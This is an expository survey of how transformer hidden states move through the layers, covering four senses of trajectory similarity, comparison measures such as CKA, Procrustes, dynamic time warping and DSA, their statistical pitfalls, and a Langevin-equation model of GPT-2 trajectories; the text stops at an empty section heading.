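# Hidden-State Trajectories in Transformers: Whether Different Tokens and Different Models Follow Similar Paths Through the Layers

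## What a hidden-state trajectory is, and four ways trajectories can be similar

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, turns each piece of its input text into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Each layer of the network then changes that vector. The successive versions trace a path through a high-dimensional space, from the first layer to the last, and this path is that piece of text's hidden-state trajectory. Researchers compare trajectories to find out whether different words, and even different models, go through the same sequence of changes. If they do, a computation that takes millions of arithmetic operations per layer might have a much shorter description, and findings about one model might carry over to others. Whether they do depends a good deal on what counts as similar.

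### From text to a path

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number that selects one row of a large learned table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token's starting vector. Some models, including GPT-2, add another vector that encodes the token's position in the text. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked mainly with the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters. It has 24 layers, a vocabulary of 50,257 entries and vectors of 1,024 numbers each, so a text of 50 tokens enters the first layer as 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers.

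Every layer consists of an attention part and a feed-forward part. Attention carries information from one position in the text to another. It computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position, all three shorter than that vector. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much weight the first position gives to the second. Each position's weights sum to one, and the position receives the weighted sum of the values. Several copies of this computation, called "heads", run in parallel, and the layer adds up their results. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions.

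The feed-forward part works on each position separately. One matrix expands the vector, usually to several times its width, a nonlinear function acts on the result, and a second matrix brings it back to the original width. Each layer has its own matrices and uses them at every position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, describes a rough division of labour in which attention mainly routes and combines information, while the feed-forward part often transforms features and retrieves facts.

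Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it. For a single token position, the effect of one layer is therefore

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l), context),

where x(l) is the hidden state of the position after l layers, x(0) is the starting vector, f is the combined output of the next layer's two parts, and "context" stands for the vectors at the other positions on which attention can draw. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. The difference x(l+1) − x(l) is one step of the trajectory, and the last hidden state equals the starting vector plus the sum of all steps. The addition is what justifies talk of a path in the first place. If each layer put out a fresh vector instead, it could do so in coordinates of its own, and subtracting one layer's state from the next would yield nothing meaningful.

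*Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls the same list of states a "residual trajectory". Studies also differ on whether to count the starting vector as a point on the path. Sarfati and colleagues leave it out and get 24 points from the 24 layers of their GPT-2. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, includes it and gets 13 points from the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small open model.

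### Across layers or across words, and which token

The word "trajectory" has a second meaning in this literature. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) distinguish a vertical trajectory, which follows one token through the layers, from a horizontal one, which stays at a fixed layer and follows the newest token as the model generates text. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) studies horizontal trajectories made up of final-layer states at up to 512 successive generated tokens. Horizontal trajectories also have the longer history. Barez and colleagues recount that in 1991 Elman analysed how the hidden states of a simple recurrent network moved as it processed the successive words of a sentence.

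Along a horizontal trajectory, the model applies the same function once per generated token. The function changes at each step of a vertical trajectory because every layer has its own weights, as Jaca and colleagues point out. A result about chaos or attractors in generated text therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to the path through the layers. The question of whether tokens and models follow similar paths is about the path through the layers.

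A text of 50 tokens has 50 such paths, and most studies keep only the last, because the model predicts the token after the text from the final hidden state at the last position. An output head multiplies that state by a matrix with one column per vocabulary entry, which gives a score for every possible next token. Sarfati and colleagues therefore call the last token the "pilot" token. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) also uses only the last position. This position is also the only one that can attend to the whole text.

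Some papers instead average hidden states over several tokens, which affects what their results mean. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) average the hidden states of all tokens in a prompt at each layer when the prompt has more than one token. Quemy averages over a whole corpus. For the word "dog", he collects every position directly before "dog", such as "the" in "he walked the dog" and "her" in "she fed her dog", and takes the mean of their states at each layer. The result is the average path towards predicting "dog", starting from the words that precede it rather than from "dog" itself. Averaging removes much of what the particular context contributes to each step, so similarity between averaged paths is weaker evidence about individual tokens than it may seem.

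The idea that layers improve a guess step by step, called iterative inference, is older than any of these studies. Quemy names Jastrzebski and colleagues (2018) as an early source. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the output head to a hidden state from an intermediate layer to show the prediction formed by that depth. Chen and colleagues (2018) treated residual networks as discretised differential equations. The update rule has the form of Euler's method, which approximates the solution of an equation dx/dt = f(x, t), here in steps of length one and with depth in place of time.

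### Four senses of "similar"

Authors who report that trajectories are similar mean at least four different things by it.

In sense (a), two trajectories are similar if they share a route, meaning that their hidden states lie in the same region of the space after each layer and their steps point in the same direction. Sarfati and colleagues cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token chunks, passed them through GPT-2 and found that the trajectories formed a bundle around a common average path. How similar the routes are depends on how far the tokens move together compared with how far they spread apart.

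Tokens can also obey one law of motion, which is sense (b). Strictly speaking they always do, since the same weights act on every position. The claim only becomes interesting when the law is much simpler than the network and leaves out the context:

x(l+1) = x(l) + a(x(l)) + noise.

Here the drift a may differ from layer to layer, but within a layer it depends only on the current hidden state, not separately on the token or the surrounding text. The real trajectory contains no randomness, as Sarfati and colleagues stress. The noise term stands for whatever the fitted rule fails to predict from the current state alone, including the influence of the other words. The size of this term is therefore as much a part of the finding as the drift.

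Sense (c) concerns relations between inputs, and it allows a comparison of different models. Wolfram and Schein gave the same 2,048 web texts to each of their models. For each text at each layer, they listed the ten other texts with the most similar hidden states, then counted how many entries two such lists shared. Two models are alike in this sense if their lists overlap at matching depths, say a third of the way through each model, and overlap less at depths that do not match. The second condition is needed because if a text had the same neighbours at every layer, agreement between models would not be evidence about the path between the first layer and the last.

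In sense (d), two trajectories are similar if a summary number follows the same curve over depth in both. The measures Pandey and colleagues compute include the length of each step and the angle by which the path turns from one step to the next. These curves are easy to compare between two tokens or two models, but they contain little information about the paths themselves, because many different paths have the same step lengths.

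Two trajectories can be similar in some of these senses but not others. Suppose that each hidden state has only two numbers and every layer doubles the vector. Token A starts at (1, 0) and passes through (2, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0). Token B starts at (−1, 0) and passes through (−2, 0), (−4, 0) and (−8, 0). Both tokens follow the same law without any noise, and their steps have the same lengths (1, 2 and 4), so they are alike in senses (b) and (d). But they take different routes, stepping in opposite directions at every layer while the distance between them grows from 2 to 16.

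Sarfati and colleagues reset the weights of GPT-2 to random values and passed the chunks of *Walden* through this untrained network. The trajectories were straight and almost parallel, so the tokens moved in a common direction. But they did not follow the type of law that had described the trained model, a rotation and a stretching plus noise that grows with depth. The untrained network may still follow a simple law, and the parallel paths suggest an even simpler one, in which each layer adds nearly the same vector to every token. The experiment shows that a common direction can arise without training, so it is not by itself evidence of learned computation.

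### Why two models have no common route

Sense (a) applies within one model. Between models, the obvious obstacle is the width of the hidden states. The three models that Pandey and colleagues examine have hidden states of 768 numbers (GPT-2 small), 2,048 (TinyLlama) and 1,536 (Qwen2.5-1.5B). We can't subtract a vector of 768 numbers from one of 2,048, so we can't say whether the two lie in the same region. The models also have different numbers of layers (12, 22 and 28), but this is a lesser problem because we can match layers by relative depth, for instance layer 6 of 12 with layer 11 of 22.

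Equal widths would not help much, because the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove this for transformers that use RMSNorm, an operation that rescales each vector to a standard length before the next part of the network processes it. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, which changes neither lengths nor angles, and let Qᵀ be its transpose, which undoes it. The argument then runs as follows:

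1. Multiply the embedding matrix by Q. Every starting vector x, written as a row, becomes xQ.
2. RMSNorm only divides by the length, which Q leaves as it was. The normalised vector therefore also turns by Q and is otherwise the same.
3. Multiply by Qᵀ every matrix through which attention and the feed-forward part take their input. The rotation cancels, and both parts receive the same numbers as before.
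4. Multiply by Q every matrix (and every added constant vector) through which they produce their output, so that the output turns in the same way as the stream to which the layer adds it.
5. Multiply the matrix of the output head by Qᵀ. The rotation cancels once more.

All predictions stay the same, but every hidden state at every layer has moved. In the simplest case, Q reverses the sign of each number. A token that used to pass through (1, 0), (2, 0), (4, 0) and (8, 0) now passes through (−1, 0), (−2, 0), (−4, 0) and (−8, 0). These are the paths of tokens A and B from the toy case. The contrast between them was real inside one model, because both paths used the same axes, but it may mean nothing between two models.

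Unlike RMSNorm, the older LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers from each of them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this treats the direction in which all numbers are equal differently from the rest. An arbitrary rotation can therefore change the computation. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which gives an equivalent model that uses RMSNorm and can be rotated freely. Even without this change, the effect of a rotation may be minor. In *ARO*, a paper on training methods, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) rotated a transformer of about one million parameters and found a very small shift in its next-token predictions with LayerNorm and practically none with RMSNorm. The network was small and had random weights, so this is weak evidence about large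 trained models.

The same test produced a considerably larger shift when each matrix had its own rotation. The embeddings, all layers and the output head must share the same rotation because each layer adds to what earlier layers left in the residual stream. Trajectories therefore remain comparable within a model, because all its tokens and layers share the same axes, whatever they are.

Rotations preserve distances and angles, so they do not change the nearest neighbours of sense (c) or the step lengths and turning angles of sense (d). Doubling the starting vectors and everything the layers add to them does not change the predictions, because RMSNorm divides the factor out. Only the shape of a step-length curve, not its height, can therefore be compared between models. A law of motion can match across models only up to a change of coordinates.

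To compare the routes of two models, one has to collect their hidden states for the same texts and find the matrix that best maps one set onto the other. Any similarity then depends on the matrix as well as the models. A matrix from 768 to 2,048 dimensions has about 1.6 million adjustable entries, so part of the similarity can come from the fitting alone.

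## Measures for comparing trajectories, and what can mislead them

Each of the four senses of similarity has its own measures, and almost all of them can be high for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned. A value therefore means little unless it is compared with the same measure's value for random data, an untrained network or wrongly paired texts.

### Steps, lengths and angles within one model

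Let s(l) = x(l) − x(l−1) be the step at layer l, L the number of steps and ‖v‖ the length of a vector v. The usual way to compare two directions is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The cosine between two tokens' steps at the same layer tests one half of sense (a), the shared direction. The other half, location, requires the distance between their hidden states, relative to the usual distance between tokens at that layer.

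Other measures reduce a single trajectory to one number, or one number per layer, so they belong to sense (d). In the table, u(l) is the step s(l) rescaled to length one.

| Measure | Formula | Straight path | L equally long steps, all at right angles to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | Σ ‖s(l)‖ | distance from start to end | √L times that distance |
| Turning angle | arccos of cos(s(l), s(l+1)) | 0° | 90° |
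| Length-to-chord ratio | Σ ‖s(l)‖ / ‖x(L) − x(0)‖ | 1 | √L |
| Line-shape score | L / ‖Σ u(l)‖ | 1 | √L |

Pandey and colleagues use the first two. The line-shape score comes from Gai and Zhang (2021), and *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models. Unlike the length-to-chord ratio, it counts every step equally. For example, a path with the steps (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, 0) makes two right-angled turns, but its length-to-chord ratio is only 1.01 because the last step is much longer than the others. Its line-shape score is 1.34. If the steps are all perpendicular to one another, the score is 3.5 for 12 layers and 5.3 for 28, so the same score can mean different things in a shallow and a deep model.

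Pandey and colleagues also compute the cosine between a token's hidden states at consecutive layers. This tends to be high whatever the layer does, because the layer only adds to the existing hidden state. If the layer adds a vector a quarter as long as the hidden state and at right angles to it, the cosine is still 0.97.

The same continuity makes any rule that predicts the next hidden state from the present one look more accurate than it is. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) fitted a single matrix to all the layer-to-layer transitions of Qwen2.5-3B, a 36-layer model, on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. On five subjects, the matrix's predictions were off by an average of 19% of the next state's length, compared with 24.5% for predicting no change. Under their formula for variance explained (one minus the squared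 error), an error of 24.5% at a layer counts as 94% explained. The improvement over the no-change prediction is therefore a better measure, and here the matrix reduced the error by about a fifth.

Turning angles have two baselines. In many dimensions, the angle between unrelated steps is about 90°. If the states themselves are unrelated, the angle between consecutive steps is about 120°, because each state is the end of one step and the start of the next. One of Pandey and colleagues' controls is to shuffle the order of the layers before computing lengths and angles, which pushes the path towards the second case. The residual stream keeps consecutive states close together even in an untrained network, so a difference between the real and shuffled paths is weak evidence.

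### What a common translation does to cosines

Suppose that at some layer every token's step consists of a common part of length c and an individual part of length r. The individual parts are at right angles to the common part and to each other, so the tokens share nothing except what the layer adds to all of them. The dot product of two steps is then c², the squared length of each step is c² + r², and

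cos = c² / (c² + r²).

If the common part is three times as long as the individual part, the steps of two unrelated tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The similarity is 0.5 if the two parts are equally long, and 0.1 if the common part is one third as long as the individual part.

Two tokens' hidden states can look even more alike than their steps. Suppose that at each of 24 layers, a token's step is the sum of a part common to both tokens and a part specific to that token, each of length one. The common part always points the same way, while each token-specific part is orthogonal to the common part and to every other token-specific part. The cosine between the two tokens' steps is then 0.5 at every layer. Over the 24 layers, the common parts add up to a vector of length 24, but each token's specific parts add up to one of length √24, or about 4.9. Ignoring the starting vectors, the cosine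 between the final states is therefore 576/600 = 0.96.

Centring controls for this by subtracting each layer's mean step, computed over many tokens, from every step at that layer. In the example, this leaves the individual parts and a small remainder, because the mean also contains a little of each token's individual part. For n tokens, the remaining cosine is −1/(n − 1). With 1,000 tokens that is about −0.001, which is practically zero, but with two tokens it is −1, so centring on only a few prompts makes steps falsely appear to point in opposite directions. Taking the mean from m tokens in separate texts avoids this and gives a cosine of 1/(m + 1).

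The raw cosine correctly includes the common translation, which is real movement and part of the route. But this translation is the same for every input and cannot by itself distinguish one text from another, so both the common share of the squared step length, c²/(c² + r²), and the cosines after centring are worth reporting. If related tokens still agree more than unrelated ones after centring, they share more than a translation. An untrained model is also needed as a control, because Sarfati and colleagues found nearly parallel trajectories in a GPT-2 with random weights.

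A large mean can also make the results of a singular value decomposition misleading. This method finds the perpendicular directions that account for as much as possible of the squared length of a set of vectors. For the raw steps of 1,000 tokens with c = 3r, the first direction is the mean step. It accounts for 90% of the squared length, which can make the steps look almost one-dimensional, but after centring no direction accounts for more than about 0.1%.

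### Long vectors, large coordinates and flat pictures

The norm of a hidden state usually grows with depth. To test whether the growth is exponential, Aubry and colleagues take ln(‖x(l)‖/‖x(l−1)‖) at each layer and divide its variance over the layers by its squared mean, which gives zero for a constant growth rate. They found roughly exponential growth in most of the trajectories they examined, and it emerged during training. With such growth, a comparison of total path lengths can depend mostly on the last few layers. For example, if a hidden state keeps its direction and grows by 20% per layer over 24 layers, the last four steps make up more than half of the path length.

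Growth in vector length can also produce a false trend. Pandey and colleagues define a convergence index for a category of prompts, such as animals, as the mean distance to prompts outside the category minus the mean distance within it. If all vectors double in length from one layer to the next and nothing else changes, this index doubles too. Dividing the index by the mean distance between all prompts at the same layer removes this effect. Shuffling the category labels, one of the controls they describe, brings the index close to zero at every layer, but the index for the real labels still grows with vector length.

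Hidden states in trained transformers often have a few coordinates far larger than the rest, and these can determine the cosine similarity almost by themselves. Suppose two hidden states each have 1,000 coordinates, of which one is 100 in both and the other 999 are independently 1 or −1 at random. Their expected cosine similarity is 10,000/10,999, or about 0.91, even though the 999 random coordinates are unrelated. Centring removes a large coordinate if it is the same for all tokens, but not if it is large for some tokens and small for others. In that case, one can drop the largest coordinates and check whether the result still holds, or divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the result depend on the choice of axes, so rotating the model's hidden space would change it.

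Plots of trajectories in two or three dimensions are probably the most persuasive evidence and the easiest to misread. The usual method, principal component analysis, projects the centred data onto the directions in which they vary most. When the data are the hidden states of all layers together, much of the variation may be between layers rather than between tokens. The first components then show the layers along a curve, with every token close to it, and leave out the directions in which tokens differ from each other. Even a random walk in many dimensions looks like a smooth arc in such a plot. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) bases its description of a consistent path through the layers partly on this kind of projection. The path may well also exist in the full space, but the plot cannot show how closely the tokens follow it there.

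Pandey and colleagues compute all their measures in the full space and use projections only for pictures. They fit the projection to the starting vectors and apply it unchanged to all later layers. This keeps the axes fixed, but the pictures omit movement in directions in which the starting vectors hardly differ. Researchers could guard against most misreadings by stating how much of the variation a projection retains and showing an untrained network in the same kind of plot.

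### Relations between inputs

Measures for sense (c) start from the same n texts in both models. Put the hidden states at one layer of the first model into a matrix X with one row per text, do the same for the second model with Y, and subtract from each column its mean. Linear CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues brought into the study of neural networks in 2019, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

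where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an easier way to see what this does. Each model yields a table of dot products between every pair of texts, and as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out, CKA is the cosine between the two tables after centring. The widths of the models therefore need not match. Rotating one model or multiplying all its vectors by a constant does not affect the score. Stretching some directions more than others does, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes.

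CKA is inflated when there are few texts and the vectors are long. For two independent sets of random vectors, the expected score is roughly d/(d + n), where d is the number of numbers in each vector and n is the number of texts. With d = 1,024, the score is about 0.91 for 100 texts and 0.09 for 10,000. The inflation comes from the diagonals of the two tables that CKA compares, which hold the dot product of each text's vector with itself. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so in both tables the diagonal entries are much larger than the others. Hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions than they have numbers, which makes the bias smaller in practice. However, *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that such small samples are common in work that uses CKA to identify the origin of a language model.

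A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) tested this version on random matrices with 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns, and the score correctly indicated no similarity at every width. However, according to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), no estimator of CKA is entirely free of bias.

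CKA can also understate similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical representations and adds strong, irrelevant noise to one of them. The score then falls to the order of √(k/P), where P is the number of inputs and k is the number of dimensions of shared content. With 1,000 inputs and 10 dimensions, the score is about 0.1. Two models can therefore have a low score even when they hold the same information, if their representations also contain different irrelevant content.

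Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores everything except each text's closest companions. If A(i) and B(i) are the sets of the k nearest neighbours of text i in the two models, then

overlap = average over i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k,

where the vertical bars count the texts that are in both sets. By chance alone the overlap is k/(n − 1). For the 2,048 texts and ten neighbours of Wolfram and Schein that is 0.5%, so even a modest measured overlap lies far above it. Smaller collections need more care. Kayal and Dashti compare the 57 MMLU subjects by how Qwen2.5-3B transforms their questions, and for 72% of subjects the nearest neighbour comes from the same broad category, such as the humanities. There are only four categories, and chance would give 24%.

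Matching each text in one model with a randomly chosen text in the other and recomputing the score gives the chance level without a formula. A score above this level shows only that both models' hidden states reflect something about the same texts. Within each network, trained or not, texts that end in the same token have the same token embedding at the last position, so even two untrained networks can agree on which texts are neighbours. Comparison with untrained networks is therefore a stricter control here than shuffling the pairs.

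The choice of texts can also affect the result. In a comparison of image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that measures sensitive mainly to close neighbours depended more on the particular images than linear CKA did. Nearest-neighbour overlap is one such measure, so it is sensible to repeat it on different collections of text. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes a compromise from Huh and colleagues (2024), which computes CKA only over pairs of inputs that are mutual near neighbours in both models.

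### Maps from one model to another

The map between two models' spaces can be more or less flexible. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises ‖X − YQ‖, after padding the narrower model's hidden states with zeros if the widths differ. An affine map, fitted by linear regression, can also stretch, flatten and shift the space, and has about twice as many degrees of freedom as a rotation.

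An affine map from 768 numbers can perfectly fit any targets for up to 769 texts, even pure noise, provided the inputs are not degenerate. With 1,000 texts, it still accounts for about 77% of the variance of random targets. Rotations are less flexible because they preserve distances and angles, but they can also mislead on small samples. A few random vectors in a high-dimensional space all have nearly the same length and are nearly perpendicular, so a rotation can align one set almost exactly with another. CKA is misleading on small samples for the same reason.

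Measuring a map's error on texts that were not used to fit it guards against overfitting. The held-out texts should come from different documents than the fitting texts, since neighbouring passages resemble each other. Fitting the map to shuffled pairs of hidden states shows the error to expect when the paired states do not correspond.

To compare two models, one can fit a separate map between their hidden states at each layer or a single map for all layers. Separate maps can compensate for any difference in how the hidden states change between layers, so good fits show only that the states at each depth are related. All layers of a transformer share the axes of its residual stream, so if two models follow the same path in different coordinates, one map should be enough. A single map that works on held-out texts at every depth is therefore much stronger evidence that the models follow the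 same path.

### Which layer corresponds to which

Matching layers by relative depth assumes that two models spread the same process evenly over their layers. The matching point often falls between two layers, so its value, which can be a hidden state or a summary number, has to be interpolated. In a 12-layer model, for instance, a relative depth of 0.4 is position 4.8, and the interpolated value is 0.2 times the value at layer 4 plus 0.8 times the value at layer 5. Step lengths must also be adjusted for the number of layers, since a model that covers the same distance in twice as many layers takes steps half as long.

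Some evidence supports the assumption. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers of various depths on the same synthetic data. The curves of similarity over depth kept their shape whatever the number of layers, as if each model had stretched one computation over its layers. The evidence from models trained on natural text is more mixed. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024) studied 43 language models from ten families and measured how well linguistic features such as tense explain the distances between sentences at each layer. The layer where the features explained the distances best tended to lie at a similar relative depth within a family but at different relative depths in different families.

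Dynamic time warping drops the assumption of even spacing. Sakoe and Chiba developed it in the 1970s to match spoken words pronounced at different speeds. The method needs a cost for matching any layer of one model with any layer of the other. It then fills in a table with a row for each layer of the first model and a column for each layer of the second, starting at the top left. Each entry is the cost of matching that row's layer with that column's layer, plus the smallest of the three entries next to it that are already filled in: the one above, the one to the left and the one diagonally between them. The entry at the bottom right is the cost of the cheapest matching that never goes backwards. The curves 0, 1, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 1, 2 differ by 2 when compared layer by layer. Their warped distance is zero, since the second is the first with a different timing.

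Jalouzot and colleagues applied warping along depth to sequences of feature-importance profiles, one per layer, rather than to hidden states. To build the profiles, they used about 7,700 artificial sentences with 12 known features. For each layer, they fitted a weighted distance over these features to the distances between the sentences' last-token states, then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much the fit worsened. Models from the same family had similar sequences of profiles, as did models released at similar times. The result concerns similarity in sense (d), because two models can assign the same importances to the features and still arrange the sentences differently.

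Warping can hide differences in timing that a researcher may want to measure. To limit this, Sakoe and Chiba used a band that restricts how far apart matched positions can be. Shuffling one model's layers and warping again shows how low a distance the method can produce when the trajectories share no common order. Results can also depend on the warping settings. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) uses warping along sequence positions rather than depth, to match speech frames with text tokens inside a model. Its results depended more on the settings when the matching used layer 0 than when it used later layers.

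### Comparing laws of motion

Dynamical similarity analysis, or DSA, is the most direct test of sense (b) across systems. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry* (2023), proceed in three stages:

1. Join each state to a number of earlier states from the same trajectory. The longer vector can make a nonlinear process look approximately linear.
2. Reduce these vectors to r coordinates and fit a matrix A that predicts each from the one before.
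3. Compare the matrices of the two systems up to a rotation of the coordinates, by minimising ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖ over orthogonal matrices C.

DSA applies the rotation to the law rather than to the states, as Procrustes analysis does, so C appears on both sides. Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 recurrent networks on a small memory task that all of them solve with the same mechanism. Procrustes distances separated the networks by architecture, whereas DSA put nearly all of them close together. DSA also distinguished three kinds of network that had different laws but whose inputs had been tuned to make their average trajectories coincide. The noise in individual runs revealed the difference, so relying on averaged paths can hide differences in the underlying laws.

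All of these comparisons track changes over time or training. Ostrow and colleagues suggest DSA would suit transformers, but no one appears to have applied DSA itself to transformer depth. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) presents a faster version and tests it on simulated systems and recurrent networks. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) applies DSA over six successive input frames.

DSA is not well suited to trajectories through layers. It assumes that one law governs the whole trajectory, but each transformer layer has its own weights. The trajectories are also short. Ostrow and colleagues used between 4 and 100 earlier states, and a 12-layer model has only 13 states, enough for four overlapping windows of ten. Finally, DSA would have to treat attention as an outside input to a single token's trajectory. The Kempner Institute's *InputDSA* extends the method to systems with such inputs.

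The matrix that Kayal and Dashti fit across all layers is the closest analogue of DSA for trajectories through the layers. They skip DSA's first stage, joining earlier states, which Ostrow and colleagues found necessary to recognise two recurrent networks as similar. They also compare subjects within one model rather than different models. For each subject, they take the 50 directions that contribute most to the fitted motion and measure the angles between the subspaces these directions span. To check that the result does not depend on the particular prompts, they repeat the fit on separate halves of each subject's questions. In about 97% of cases, a half is closest to the other half of the same subject.

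The eigenvalues of a fitted matrix, the factors by which it scales its eigenvectors, are useful for comparing models because they do not depend on the coordinates. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) builds a test of this kind and treats the output of attention as an outside input. Under its criterion, two copies of the same architecture trained from different random seeds counted as distinct. That may be correct, or the criterion may be too strict to be useful. Controls for false similarity cannot settle this, so the criterion has to be tested on pairs of models known to be alike, such as a model and a rotated copy of itself, and then on pairs that differ by a known amount.

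## Observing many tokens in one model: the evidence for a common path

The simplest way to look for a common path is to pass thousands of texts through one model and record the hidden state of each text's last token at every layer. Sarfati and colleagues did this with GPT-2 medium and found that the trajectories form a bundle, which they described with a fairly simple equation. However, their tests of the equation give more evidence about the overall distribution of tokens than about the path of any single token.

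### The bundle in GPT-2

The inputs were 3,000 to 14,000 pieces of *Walden*, each 50 tokens long, which could begin or end mid-sentence. After each layer, the hidden states of the pieces' last tokens form a cloud of points in 1,024 dimensions. A singular value decomposition gives the cloud's main directions and a singular value for each, which measures how far the points extend along it. Plotted along the last layer's first three main directions, 1,000 trajectories form a tight bundle. Along some directions, the average movement is large compared with the differences between tokens, and the clouds from different layers form separate clusters.

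Sarfati and colleagues did not subtract the mean from the data before the decomposition, so the first main direction lies close to the average hidden state. Its singular value is so much larger than the others that they left it out of their plot of singular values. Their picture of the bundle does include this direction, in which the tokens agree most, but omits 1,021 others in which they may differ.

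Part of the agreement may come from the set-up. Every last token is at position 50, so GPT-2 adds the same position vector to each token's starting vector, and the trajectories share this component before the first layer. This probably doesn't explain all of the agreement, because similar patterns appear in Llama and Mistral models, which don't add position vectors. Testing pieces of varying length would show how much the shared vector matters.

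### How many directions the tokens use

To test how much of the space is needed to predict the next token, Sarfati and colleagues kept only the part of the hidden state along the first K main directions after each layer. They compared the resulting next-token probabilities with the original ones using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With K = 256, a quarter of the full width, the divergence was about 10% of its average value for two unrelated texts, so most of the next-token distribution was preserved.

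The 256 directions turn slightly from one layer to the next. Across all the layers, they span the entire space, so no fixed three quarters of it can be discarded. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the trajectories as lying on a curved surface, or manifold, of about 256 dimensions.

The test constrains where tokens' hidden states can lie, but it doesn't measure how similar their paths are, because a 256-dimensional space can hold 256 tokens whose hidden states are all at right angles to one another. Sarfati and colleagues stress that variation between individual trajectories is essential for predicting the next token.

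### An equation for the moving cloud

The main directions and singular values change smoothly with depth, which suggests that the cloud turns and stretches as it moves. Sarfati and colleagues turned this into a law of motion that predicts a token's hidden state at a later layer m from its state at layer l:

x(m) = R(m) Λ(l, m) R(l)ᵀ x(l) + w(l, m).

R(l) is the matrix whose columns are the main directions at layer l, and w is the noise. Read from right to left, the drift has three parts:

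1. R(l)ᵀ gives the token's coordinates along the main directions at layer l.
2. Λ(l, m) multiplies the i-th coordinate by σᵢ(m)/σᵢ(l), the ratio of the i-th singular values at the two layers.
3. R(m) places the stretched coordinates along the main directions at layer m.

For example, if the cloud is twice as long in its third direction at layer 16 as at layer 12, the rule doubles each token's third coordinate. The rule has no separate term for movement the tokens share. Because the mean is not subtracted from the data, this shared movement appears mostly as the first direction turning and lengthening.

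For the noise, they subtracted the predicted positions from the true ones. Outside the earliest layers, the differences looked Gaussian, with a mean close to zero and about the same variance in nearly every coordinate. The variance grew exponentially with the layer predicted, and they modelled it as

variance of each coordinate of w = α exp(λm).

For GPT-2 they report α ≈ 0.64 and λ ≈ 0.18, so the variance grows by about 20% per layer. For Llama 2 they report α ≈ −5.4, which cannot be right because a variance is never negative. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the variance, and probably printed its intercept, ln α, instead of α. If so, the base-10 logarithm of the variance in Llama 2 rises from about −2.1 at layer 2 to 1.4 at layer 32, which roughly agrees with the scale of their plot. α would then be about 0.0045 for Llama 2 and, if the GPT-2 value has the same error, about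 1.9 for GPT-2.

The equation also has a continuous version. Let t be depth as a continuous variable, R′ the rate at which R changes and G a diagonal matrix with the relative growth rates σᵢ′/σᵢ. Over a very small increase dt in depth, R becomes R + R′dt and the stretch is I + G dt, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. Multiplying these out and dropping the term in dt² gives

dx = [R′Rᵀ + R G Rᵀ] x dt + √(αλ exp(λt)) dW.

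This is a Langevin equation, the type physicists use for a particle that drifts in a current while molecules knock it about at random. Its terms have the following meanings:

- R′Rᵀ x turns the hidden state along with the cloud. This movement is always at right angles to x, so it does not change the length.
- R G Rᵀ x stretches or shrinks the hidden state along the current main directions. If a singular value is growing by 5% per layer, so is the token's coordinate in that direction.
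- dW is the increment of a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose pushes are independent of one another and of the token's position. The factor in front makes variance accumulate at the rate αλ exp(λt), which is how fast α exp(λt) grows.

GPT-2 has no hidden states between its layers, so the continuous path depends on how one interpolates R and the singular values. Sarfati and colleagues attach no meaning to the positions between layers. They also give the corresponding Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the density of the whole cloud changes rather than the path of one token.

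They emphasise how few parameters the description needs. The noise has only two, but the drift takes about 12.6 million, because each layer has its own rotation and a rotation in 1,024 dimensions has 523,776 free numbers. This is still only about a twenty-eighth of GPT-2 medium's 355 million parameters, and the equation ignores the other words in the text.

### What the tests of the equation measure

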